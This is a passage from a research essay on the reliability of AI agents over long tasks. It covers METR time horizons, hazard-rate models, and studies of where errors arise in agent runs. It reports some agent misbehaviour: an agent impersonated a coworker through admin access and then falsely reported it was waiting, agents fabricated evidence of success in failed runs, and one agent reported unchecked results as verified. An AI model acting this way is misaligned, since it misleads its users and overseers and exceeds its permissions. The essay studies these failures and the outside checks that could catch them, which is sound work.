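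Faisal reports that the slowdown had not appeared by November, when METR's latest doubling time was 3.6 months. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), which discusses an investigation by METR, says that progress on an internal index of capabilities at Anthropic was about twice as fast over the previous year as in the year before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. The investigators thought that AI's own contribution to research was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. If so, agents are helping to remove their own weaknesses. The public cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on. The agents behind the speed-up also worked with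 human researchers, who could step in when something went wrong.

Forecasters have also overestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had thought an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 was plausible, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-writers on *AI 2027* moved their date for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. But according to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo shortened his timeline in early 2026, moving his median date for when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than its AI coders from late 2029 to mid-2028. The record gives good reason to distrust confident claims that agents are about to stall, but it does not show that forecasts always underestimate progress.

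### From tidy tasks to untidy ones

Almost all of these measurements come from tidy work. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with automatic scoring, and says most jobs are not like this. Its human testers start with no knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. Wiblin suggests that someone who already knew the software might sometimes need only a tenth of that time.

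Horizons vary greatly even within software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on big software tasks with easily checked results than on METR's tasks. The essay's forecast had assumed it would be about four times longer. The horizon is shorter on randomly chosen tasks from inside AI companies than on METR's tasks.

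*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a much larger gap between benchmarks and real work. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives the best models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the horizon OpenAI estimated from its own internal work, which would be about 12 minutes. The comparison is rough because the 26.7-hour figure was converted from a general index of capabilities.

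Even a 133-fold gap would not prove that friction lasts. If horizons on untidy work stayed 133 times shorter but doubled every four months, as horizons on tidy work have, they would reach today's tidy level after about seven doublings, so friction would delay agents by about 28 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If this continues, progress on tidy tasks will reveal little about progress on untidy ones. A few months of data from one company cannot settle whether the gap is widening, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also leaves the question open. It finds a clear acceleration since 2024 but warns that progress may not have accelerated on tasks whose results are hard to check.

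### Patience, numbers and second attempts

Agents avoid some of what slows people down. They don't get tired or discouraged, so they can check the same booking every hour for a week. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go and need to look up less. Taking fewer actions should also give them fewer chances to make a mistake.

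A company can run thousands of copies of an agent at once, which helps more with long projects because they are easier to divide than short ones. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully split the work of fixing one bug, since each step depends on the one before, but a month-long project can be broken into parts. Cotra suspects that many large software projects are really collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size. Some agents would manage, others would do the parts, and all of them would keep far more thorough records than people have the patience to keep.

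A colleague of Cotra at METR has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would take instead of one person. The two times are similar for tasks of up to about 20 hours but may differ widely beyond that. If team time is the better measure, time horizons measured by how long one person would take should start to grow faster than exponentially.

Cotra expects that dividing up the work will probably not fully succeed. People benefit from understanding the whole project in ways that written tasks do not capture. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs the wider picture might take two months. A large team of agents would also bring back the friction that Clausewitz found inside armies. The copies share their training, but each sees different things during the job and has to report them to the others. The AI Village's invented contacts spread through such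 reports.

Second attempts help only with some failures. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, unlimited retries would have raised its success rate from about half to about two-thirds, because it never solved the remaining third. This gain assumes that somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. The agent must also be able to start again from the same place, which is easy with a copy of a computer program but often impossible elsewhere. If an agent pays a deposit to the wrong hall, its next attempt begins with less money and less time. Running a thousand copies of the agent would not make a hall manager reply faster, and the manager might not reply at all if every copy wrote to them.

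### Simpler plans

A better planner can choose a plan that avoids obstacles instead of having to overcome each one. For the company's evening event, a good agent could look first for halls that confirm bookings immediately. It could call the manager on Monday instead of trusting the online calendar. It could also reserve two halls that offer refunds. If each booking has a one in five chance of falling through, for unrelated reasons, the chance of losing both is one in 25. None of these measures requires the agent to know in advance what will go wrong.

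The same reasoning weakens Lee's logistics argument against an AI takeover, because a more capable AI would look for a plan that needs fewer factories, workers and potential witnesses.

Some goals have no simple route. Every plan for a new chip factory includes permits, suppliers and months of adjusting machines. A planner can also simplify a job by doing less of it. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did this when they dropped their most ambitious aims. People may also give better planners bigger jobs. A company that trusts an agent to book a room may next ask it to run a conference. Watts's account of technology in war suggests that friction would reappear there. Failures would then continue even though the agent had become much better at booking rooms.

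### Questions that divide the two views

Both sides can agree that agents are improving quickly on tidy tasks and that some knowledge comes only from direct experience. Their remaining disagreement is largely about facts.

| Question | Answer that favours fading friction | Answer that favours lasting friction |
|---|---|---|
| How fast do horizons grow on untidy work? | About as fast as on tidy work, from a lower level | More slowly, so that the gap widens |
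| Do habits learned in simulations help with difficulties nobody simulated? | Yes, in most new settings | Only where the new setting resembles the training |
| How much trial and error does a field demand? | Little, because records and reasoning supply most of the missing knowledge | A great deal, and every site needs its own |
| Do copies of an agent make the same mistakes? | Seldom, so one copy can catch another's errors | Often, so extra copies add little |
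| Can an agent undo a failed attempt? | Usually, and at low cost | Often not, because the attempt spends money, time or goodwill |
| Does adding agents to a large project help? | Yes, because the work divides cleanly | Less and less, because coordination creates new errors |
| Can better planning remove dependence on other people? | For most goals | Only for small or purely digital ones |

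## Do small errors add up over a long task?

If an agent gets each step of a job right 99% of the time, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the job, its chance of success is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of steps. That is 37% for 100 steps and 0.7% for 500, so even a 1% error rate per step makes the agent almost certain to fail at the longer job.

Repairing errors greatly improves the agent's chance of finishing a long task. If it repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error, and its chance of completing 500 steps rises to 61%. Making a tenth as many errors and repairing none would have the same effect.

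*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arithmetic to argue for optimism. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, it can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with a success rate of s. It has an even chance of completing 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and 693 steps at 99.9%. The improvement is less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent do jobs ten times as long.

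Compounding therefore supports both sides of the dispute about friction. It explains why a good agent fails at long jobs and why small improvements could soon make those jobs possible. But the arithmetic assumes a constant error rate and equally hard steps, and real tasks may break both assumptions.

### A half-life for agents

Most work does not divide neatly into equal steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) measured a task's length by the minutes a person would need, as METR does. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its risk of failing is the same in each of those minutes, whether early or late in the task.

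Radioactive atoms decay in this way, and an agent's 50% time horizon then works like a half-life. An agent with a half-life of ten hours succeeds at 25% of 20-hour tasks and 12.5% of 30-hour tasks. Similarly, an agent with a 50% chance of getting through one day's work has only a 25% chance of getting through two days' work.

Ord's model also predicts how much the horizon shrinks when the user needs more reliability. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR originally estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) quotes METR's revised figures of about 20 and 55 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. Ord's prediction falls between these two ratios, but the estimates changed too much between versions to test it closely.

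The horizon shrinks quickly as the required reliability rises. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth, and each additional nine of reliability (99.9%, 99.99%) divides it by about ten. Ord calculated that, with horizons doubling every seven months, agents would reach any given task length at 99% reliability about four years after reaching it at 50%. If horizons double every four months, the delay is about two years.

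Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes. People did not fit the model. They succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which under the model implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes. The graph also combined results from people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

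### A hazard rate that seems to fall

Gus Hamilton (2026), in *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, doubted that the hazard rate is constant. Peto's paradox is that a blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person and lives longer, but does not get cancer a thousand times as often. The likely reason is that large animals evolved better ways of correcting errors in their cells. Hamilton asked whether agents might also become less likely to fail the longer they kept going.

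To find out, Hamilton fitted METR's results with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard rate to change during a task. With T as the 50% horizon, the chance of succeeding at a task of length t is:

S(t) = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

The hazard rate stays constant over time if the shape parameter k is 1, rises if k is above 1, and falls if k is below 1. Each time the elapsed time doubles, the hazard rate drops by 24% at k = 0.6 and by 35% at k = 0.37.

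Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (4 February 2026). He withdrew the constant hazard rate and gave 0.6 as the typical value of k for agents.

The table shows what each value of k would mean for an agent or person with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

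| Shape | Success on a 1-hour task | Success on a 40-hour task | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 (constant hazard rate) | 93% | 6% | 3.2 hours | 8.7 minutes |
| k = 0.6 (agents) | 84% | 20% | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds |
| k = 0.37 (people) | 74% | 31% | 28 minutes | 0.4 seconds |

For the same 50% horizon, a falling hazard rate makes an agent more likely to complete very long tasks and less likely to complete short ones. An agent with k = 0.6 is three times as likely to complete a 40-hour task as it would be under Ord's first model, but a user who needs 99% reliability could trust it only with tasks of up to half a minute.

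Hamilton found no link between a model's size and its k. Newer models had a lower hazard rate throughout the task, but it fell in much the same way as it did for older models. A later version of Ord's first essay, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), points out that halving the hazard rate at every moment doubles the horizon at every level of reliability, whatever the shape of the curve. This matches METR's finding that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same pace.

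### Why the extremes remain uncertain

The figures for very long tasks and very high reliability depend on the choice of curve, and METR's results do not show which curve is right. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with the logistic curve that METR uses, and each fitted better for seven of the models. The two curves give nearly the same results for tasks where an agent succeeds between 20% and 80% of the time. But Ord notes that the 99% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time, is only a twentieth as long with the Weibull curve as with the logistic curve.

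The Weibull curve cannot be right for tasks of every length. At k = 0.37, it implies that a skilled person with a ten-hour horizon fails 6% of one-minute tasks, which is hard to believe. The 31-second figure for agents comes from the same part of the curve, so it may be unreliable too.

METR has about 230 tasks, and none is longer than 30 hours, so any success rate for a 40-hour task is an extrapolation. A few odd failures on short tasks can also change the estimates a lot. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, written for METR (2026), Alexander Barry changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved its record, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the logistic curve became steeper when it no longer had to fit failures on easy tasks. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

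Measuring the 99% horizon directly would need many more short tasks, and METR says the result would be sensitive to broken ones. If an agent fails one task in a hundred through its own errors and another one in a hundred is broken, half of the recorded failures come from broken tasks. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the two curves at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, preferably unrelated.

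### Longer tasks are also harder

A more basic problem with using these curves to show that errors accumulate is that METR compares short tasks with different, longer tasks, which are usually harder. Hamilton acknowledges that task length and difficulty are almost the same thing in these data.

An agent that never makes random mistakes would pass every task it has the skills for and fail every other task. If 16% of one-hour tasks, 50% of ten-hour tasks and 80% of 40-hour tasks need a skill it lacks, its success rates are 84%, 50% and 20%, the same as in the table's row for k = 0.6. Its success rate falls as tasks get longer, even though no errors accumulate.

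A mixture of easy and hard tasks can also make the hazard rate appear to fall when it is constant for each kind of task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 40 hours on easy tasks and two hours on hard ones, and attempts equal numbers of both. It succeeds at 73% of two-hour tasks. If a single constant hazard rate applied to all tasks, the agent would succeed at almost no 40-hour tasks. It actually succeeds at 25% of them, and nearly all of those successes are on easy tasks. The overall hazard rate falls because the agent fails most hard tasks early, which leaves mostly easy tasks still running.

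Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that, in a standard model of tasks that differ in difficulty, a fitted k of 0.6 means only that k within each task is at least 0.6. The hazard rate within a task could therefore be falling, constant or rising. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard rate and varied their difficulty, the fitted k was 0.53. Hamilton's results therefore do not show that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, and the evidence that led Ord to give up the constant hazard rate could not rule it out.

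Tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon as 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but less than one minute for tasks picked at random. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar statistical model had produced 80% horizons for recent AI models about twice as long as METR's own estimates. The statistician suspected that Moss's figures were low because many task lengths were rough estimates, which made difficulty seem to vary more than it does.

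Separate hazards also tend to ruin the same tasks. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers planted four hazards in the surroundings of 16 models. The drops in pass rate from each hazard alone add up to 67.3 percentage points, but all four together lowered it by only 38.2. With all four present, every model did better than it would have if the losses had been independent. This counts against Wayne's suggestion that two setbacks are more than twice as bad as one, at least on average. However, 18.9% of the kinds of failure in the combined runs never appeared with the corresponding single hazards, so some combinations did cause new problems.

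### Running the same task again

Researchers can separate accidents from missing abilities by giving an agent the same task several times. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of passing each task near its horizon, two runs would both succeed 25% of the time. If it always passed half of the tasks and always failed the other half, two runs would both succeed 50% of the time. A single run would succeed 50% of the time in either case, so researchers need repeated runs to tell the two apart.

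GPT-5 was in between. It always passed about a third of the tasks, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on each of the mixed tasks, two runs of the same task would both succeed about 42% of the time. About half of all runs would fail. The tasks it never passed would account for about two-thirds of those failures, and the mixed tasks for the rest.

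Friction explains about a third of GPT-5's failures near its horizon, if we take mixed results as a sign of friction and constant failure as a sign of a missing ability.

The proportions differ between models and tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had mixed results on ten of the 19 very long tasks that Cotra examined, which suggests a larger role for friction. But in METR's data on 26 models, Fithian found that every run had the same result in 83% of the pairings of a model with a task. If the chance of success depended only on the model and the length of the task, the figure would have been about 60%. Consistent failures and consistent successes are therefore both common.

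A few repeated runs can still mislead, because an agent with a 10% chance of passing a task will fail six times in a row 53% of the time. Accumulated errors can also look like a missing ability. An agent that gets each of 500 steps right 99% of the time can do every step, but it would fail all six runs 96% of the time. Repeated failure is therefore good evidence of a missing ability only if the agent also fails some part of the task when given that part alone, starting from correct work.

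How an agent fails matters too, because it can fail on every run but make a different mistake each time. According to Intelligibberish's *Anthropic Says AI Is Too Stupid to Be Dangerous. Critics Disagree* (2026), a study called *The Hot Mess of AI* found that random mistakes increasingly outweigh systematic ones as tasks become harder and models reason for longer. This fits the prediction that friction causes different failures on different runs.

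Repeated runs can also show whether the hazard rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, an agent is as likely to pass a one-hour task in both of two runs as to pass a two-hour task in one run, because the total risk is the same. If the rate rises with k = 2, the later part of a task is riskier, so two passes of the one-hour task are as likely as one pass of a 1.4-hour task. If it falls with k = 0.6, they are as likely as one pass of a 3.2-hour task.

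Zhao applied this idea to METR's data, and none of the main analyses found a clear fall in the hazard rate. The results suggested a rise for most of the models with horizons over 100 minutes. In METR's newer dataset, nine of these ten models had a confidence interval for k entirely above 1, but none did when the analysis included only tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people. The evidence that the hazard rate rises is therefore weak, but little evidence remains that it falls.

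### Following a plan for hundreds of steps

Zhao's analysis assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. METR's data can't show whether this is true, because METR never gives agents the same task at two lengths. To measure the effect of length alone, researchers need a task they can extend without making any step harder.

Sinha and colleagues tested this in 2025. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or other knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that failure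 rate.

The models became less accurate as they went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the record of earlier answers with one containing a chosen share of errors. When the record had no errors, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors it contained, the worse they did, and using a larger model did not solve the problem. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and suggest that it arises because models learn in training to continue a text in the way it has been going.

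Versions of Qwen3 that reasoned through each turn before answering were as accurate at turn 100 when the record of earlier turns was full of errors as when it was clean. In another test, Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. Errors this rare probably cannot explain why it failed about half of METR's two-hour tasks, which again suggests that many of those failures came from missing abilities.

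All of these models are old, and leading models now reason by default, so the early collapse after 15 turns is weak evidence about current agents. The immunity to earlier errors is also limited, because Sinha and colleagues counted a step as correct if the model added the right number, even when the total was already wrong. In a real job, a correct step does not help much if it builds on a false result.

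Models that reason can still make more errors on the same steps when a task is longer. In November 2026 Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, chains of simple calculations in which each answer fed into the next. Every 24-step problem was identical to the first half of a 48-step problem. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued to 48. gpt-oss-20b got the first 48 steps right about 31 percentage points less often when the problem had 96 steps than when it had 48.

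Most of the loss for Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the question, although these added only 144 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads). For gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half. The loss therefore comes partly from the amount of material a model has to keep in order, not only from its earlier mistakes. With both models, mistakes also became more likely in the second half of at least some problems.

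When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the last 24 steps as a new problem with the correct starting value, its error rate returned to the level of a short task. This supports Wayne's advice to work in shorter stages, as long as someone or something can check each result. Both models are small, and arithmetic is much tidier than the work agents do, so the size of the effect may be quite different elsewhere. But the result shows that the start of a long task can be harder than the same steps on their own, which makes Zhao's estimates from METR's data less certain.

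### Human time as a measure of difficulty

If agents had a constant chance of failing per minute of human work, their success rate would fall steadily as tasks got longer. An agent that passed 90% of two-minute tasks would pass only about 21% of 30-minute ones. But Fithian found that tasks of these two lengths are almost equally hard for AI. At least in this range, the risk of failure rose much more slowly than the amount of human work.

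Fithian reached this result by estimating how hard each task was for all 26 models and fitting a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. The flexible curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's method did, mostly for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest models. The flat stretch may reflect which tasks METR happened to include at those lengths. Human time predicts difficulty well outside that stretch, but Fithian warns that the relationship could become flatter or steeper for tasks longer than a day.

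The time a task takes people is a less reliable guide to its difficulty for agents when the agents have to use a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of this kind of work, classed as hard for agents 76% of tasks that take people more than two hours, but also 44% of those that take people less than half an hour. Agents used more steps on tasks that took people longer, but their success tracked human time less closely, because some short tasks involve small visual details or awkward interactions with the screen. For this kind of work, human time is a poor guide to how many chances an agent has to go wrong. Zhao recommends that benchmarks also record, at fixed points during each run, whether the agent's work is still correct.

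## Where errors enter long tasks and what catches them

An agent's success rate does not show which step ruined a failed run, or whether the agent had a chance to correct the error. In 2026, several groups of researchers studied both questions by examining records of runs step by step. They found that the decisive error tends to come early, and that agents often receive evidence of it but carry on.

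### The first mistake

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), Rahman, Kim and colleagues studied 2,518 agent runs. Agents did tasks by typing commands into a terminal in 1,851 runs, fixed bugs in real software in 565, and analysed biological data in 102. Most of the agents used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements.

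A step counted as a mistake only if the decision was wrong given what the agent knew at the time and led away from every path that could still solve the task. By this definition, an agent makes no mistake when it trusts an out-of-date online calendar that it has no reason to doubt.

An AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then sorted 6,967 mistakes from the software and terminal runs using the researchers' existing list of 88 categories in ten families. It found examples of 78 categories. It also labelled each mistake as either a root fault, meaning a new error, or a consequence of an earlier one.

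| Family of mistakes | Example | Share of all mistakes | Root faults within the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Running an invalid command | 45.1% | 35% |
| Planning | Choosing an approach that cannot work | 24.0% | 46% |
| Reasoning | Assuming something untrue | 10.8% | 69% |
| Tools and surroundings | Expecting a program that is not installed | 6.9% | 75% |
| Self-assessment | Seeing trouble but keeping the same approach | 4.3% | 19% |
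| Ending the run | Declaring the job done too early | 2.7% | 62% |
| Checking | Testing the wrong thing | 2.6% | 43% |
| Perception | Ignoring an error message | 1.5% | 51% |
| Memory | Losing earlier information | 1.2% | 74% |
| Output | Reporting a wrong number | 0.9% | 68% |

Faulty actions are the most common mistakes, but about two-thirds of them follow from an earlier error. For example, an agent that wrongly believes a program is installed may issue a dozen failing commands. Errors in reasoning and planning are more likely to come first. They account for 35% of all mistakes but 46% of first mistakes. The 88 finer categories are less reliable than the ten families, because a second AI judge often chose a different category.

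*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures when errors occur in failed runs and when they become visible. The researchers collected 1,794 runs on 89 terminal tasks, using seven models in three harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked every failed run. The median failed run had 27 steps, and the median decisive error came at step 7. Agents typically did not recover after about step 12, but the first visible sign of trouble appeared only around step 16.

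In one of these runs, an agent using GPT-5 had to build a website inside a particular project folder. Its command to enter the folder failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked and built the whole site in the wrong place. It discovered the problem 21 steps later, when it tried to save its work.

Teams of agents also go wrong early. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by such teams, mostly on research questions, and found that the fault typically entered 18% of the way through. A Claude model labelled the faults. In the 88 runs where a human had already labelled the decisive step, the model's label was within one step of the human's 59% of the time.

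Measuring an error's position as a share of the run makes the error look earlier than it was, because an agent that keeps working after a fatal error makes the run longer. Even so, step 7 is early for a job that takes dozens of steps, which suggests that many agents fail because they start from a wrong belief, not because they get worse over time.

Zhao, Li and colleagues also asked why each decisive error happened. In 58% of failed runs, the agent had the information it needed, or could easily have got it, but ignored, forgot or misread it. The largest group within this 58%, making up 31% of all failures, was agents acting on an assumption they had not checked. Another 33% of failures came from a lack of knowledge or ability, and only 9% from obstacles outside the agent's control.

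Obstacles alone therefore explain few of these failures. The folder command was a small difficulty that caused a failure because the agent did not check which folder it was in, which fits the idea of friction combined with weak recovery. However, misuse of information was the largest cause in all 21 combinations of model and harness. If every model tends to act on unchecked assumptions, that tendency is closer to a single weakness that developers can work on, and better training could remove many failures that look like bad luck.

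### Failures with no turning point

In the study by Rahman and colleagues, human readers could not identify a first mistake in 588 of the 1,367 failed runs (43%). The share was 50% in software repair, 43% in terminal work and 28% in biology. Rahman and colleagues describe these failures as building up gradually over several weak decisions.

If small difficulties accumulate, many runs should fail like this, with no single step bad enough to blame. But the labels show only that no step met the definition of a mistake, and other causes would produce the same labels. An agent may have lacked some knowledge and made reasonable but wrong guesses, relied on false information it had no reason to doubt, or run out of steps. The readers may have missed a subtle error, or a faulty test may have rejected correct work. The 43% is therefore best read as a rough upper limit on how often small difficulties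 ruined a run without any decisive error. Running the same tasks again would help show how much of it is due to accumulation.

Causes outside the agents can also be hard to see in such records. In one dataset that Wang, Wen and colleagues used, 26 of 58 runs by one system ended when the model provider's content filter blocked the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The dataset's labellers blamed a different agent for 21 of those 25 failures.

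The remaining 57% of failed runs had an identifiable first mistake, so they fit Watts's point that small differences can grow into large ones, rather than the picture of many equal small troubles. In software repair, a step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal work the figures were 5% and 58%. Root faults made up 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run but 39% in the last third, as more mistakes followed from earlier ones.

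Some of this clustering would appear even if no error caused another, because hard tasks produce more errors throughout. But a thirteenfold difference is large, and the AI judge could usually trace later mistakes to an earlier step. A simple calculation that treats each step's chance of failure as independent therefore describes these runs poorly.

### Evidence that agents do not use

In 1,122 of the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the agent made an identifiable first mistake. It still solved the task in 30.5% of these runs. In 38.5%, it never acknowledged in its later reasoning that anything had gone wrong. When agents did notice, they were usually reacting to an error message. Without such a message, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. AI judges made these assessments from the agents' written reasoning, and Rahman and colleagues consider them better evidence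 of a direction than of an exact rate.

Noticing a mistake also did little to help agents recover. In both software repair and terminal work, recovery rates differed by no more than two percentage points between agents that noticed and agents that did not. An agent can see that something is wrong and still not know what caused it.

In 72% of the team runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on that evidence. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the failed runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief, so the problem came back in another form.

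Wang, Wen and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some software. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

Zhao, Li and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. Successful and failed runs produced visible error signals about equally often, in 74% and 72% of cases. But the agent responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, and did so before the run became unrecoverable in only 37% of the failed ones. This does not prove that responding caused the success, since easier tasks may give clearer signals.

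Agents that recovered took a median of five steps to do so. Only 18% of agents stopped soon after a run became unrecoverable. Another 24% kept repairing the wrong thing, and these runs accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. In 26% of failed runs the agent made up evidence of success, usually starting when the run became unrecoverable or later. An agent's own report is therefore least trustworthy when the run has gone badly.

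These failures are hard to spot because each action can look sensible by itself. In *World Model Science*, Song and Cai (2027) compared what an agent seemed to believe about its situation with the actual state of the task. They scored how far valid actions rested on false beliefs, with 1 meaning a valid action based on completely false beliefs. On a set of research questions for AI assistants, the score reached 0.857 at the steps where agents drew intermediate conclusions. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, about 84% of the failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that looked correct.

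### How the kind of work changes the failure

Agents repairing software overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases, but still solved the task 72% of the time. In terminal work, they usually noticed their first mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Software projects come with tests, which agents can run to find errors their reasoning missed and to confirm repairs. The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways, and mistakes in the terminal tasks may have been harder to recover from, but the same pattern appeared under all four harnesses they compared.

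Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, made tasks longer on purpose. Their benchmark, HORIZON, inserts necessary steps into a task or joins several tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models in four settings, and in each of them success fell sharply after a certain amount of lengthening:

- On websites, the collapse came after very few additions.
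- In operating systems and databases, agents kept a moderate success rate for longer.
- In a robot simulator, even a small extension did great damage. An agent could reliably move one coloured cube but fail completely when the task needed three steps in sequence.

A sharp drop after a gentler decline suggests that the hazard rate rises as the task grows, although the added parts may also have been harder. The four settings are difficult to compare directly because an extra part of a web task and an extra robot movement are different amounts of work.

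Wang, Bai and colleagues used an AI judge to sort the HORIZON failures into seven categories. They checked the judge against a human expert on only 40 failed runs, where the two agreed closely. About 72% of failures came from problems that arose during the run, such as poor plans, misread instructions, unnoticed changes and errors carried forward. The rest came from false assumptions and two kinds of memory problem: losing an instruction because the record had grown too long to keep, and ignoring one that was still available. The researchers report that planning and memory failures became dominant as tasks grew longer, and they doubt that larger models alone will fix them. They tested few models, and newer ones may do better.

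Agents escape wrong beliefs more easily in some settings than in others. Song and Cai found that in a simulated household, where an agent can walk into a room and look, agents quickly abandoned both mistaken and correct beliefs. Using terms from the physics of avalanches and chaos, Song and Cai conclude that errors come in clusters, that longer tasks allow larger clusters, and that there is no general threshold at which agents collapse. Early signs of strain in a customer-service task predicted later failure only slightly better than chance, and no better than the task's difficulty did.

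### Outside checks

Agents seldom catch their own errors, so an obvious remedy is to have something else check their work. For each failure, Wang, Wen and colleagues asked which safeguards could have detected the error and reached the part of the system where it was. One failure can count towards several safeguards.

| Safeguard | Share of the 95 failures it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 74% |
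| A fixed statement of the task and its limits, made at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the surroundings before acting | 43% |
| Rules that end a stalled run | 40% |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Review by a person | 33% |
| Automatic tests | 21% |

These are judgements about old records. Nobody has rerun the tasks with the safeguards in place, and a judge with access to the evidence might also have ignored it.

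Existing models are not very good at this kind of judging. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a failed run. The best result was 27% in software repair and 32% in terminal work. The models were better at deciding whether a run had failed, but they made different kinds of errors. On software runs, about two in five of the runs that GPT-5.5 reported as failures were correct, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two-thirds of the real failures.

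They therefore used their labelled runs to train a small model, Scout, to mark each step as correct or incorrect. Most steps are correct, so a model can score well by never reporting a mistake. To prevent this, the researchers scored Scout by multiplying the share of correct steps it left alone by the share of mistakes it caught, so a model that reports nothing scores zero on a failed run.

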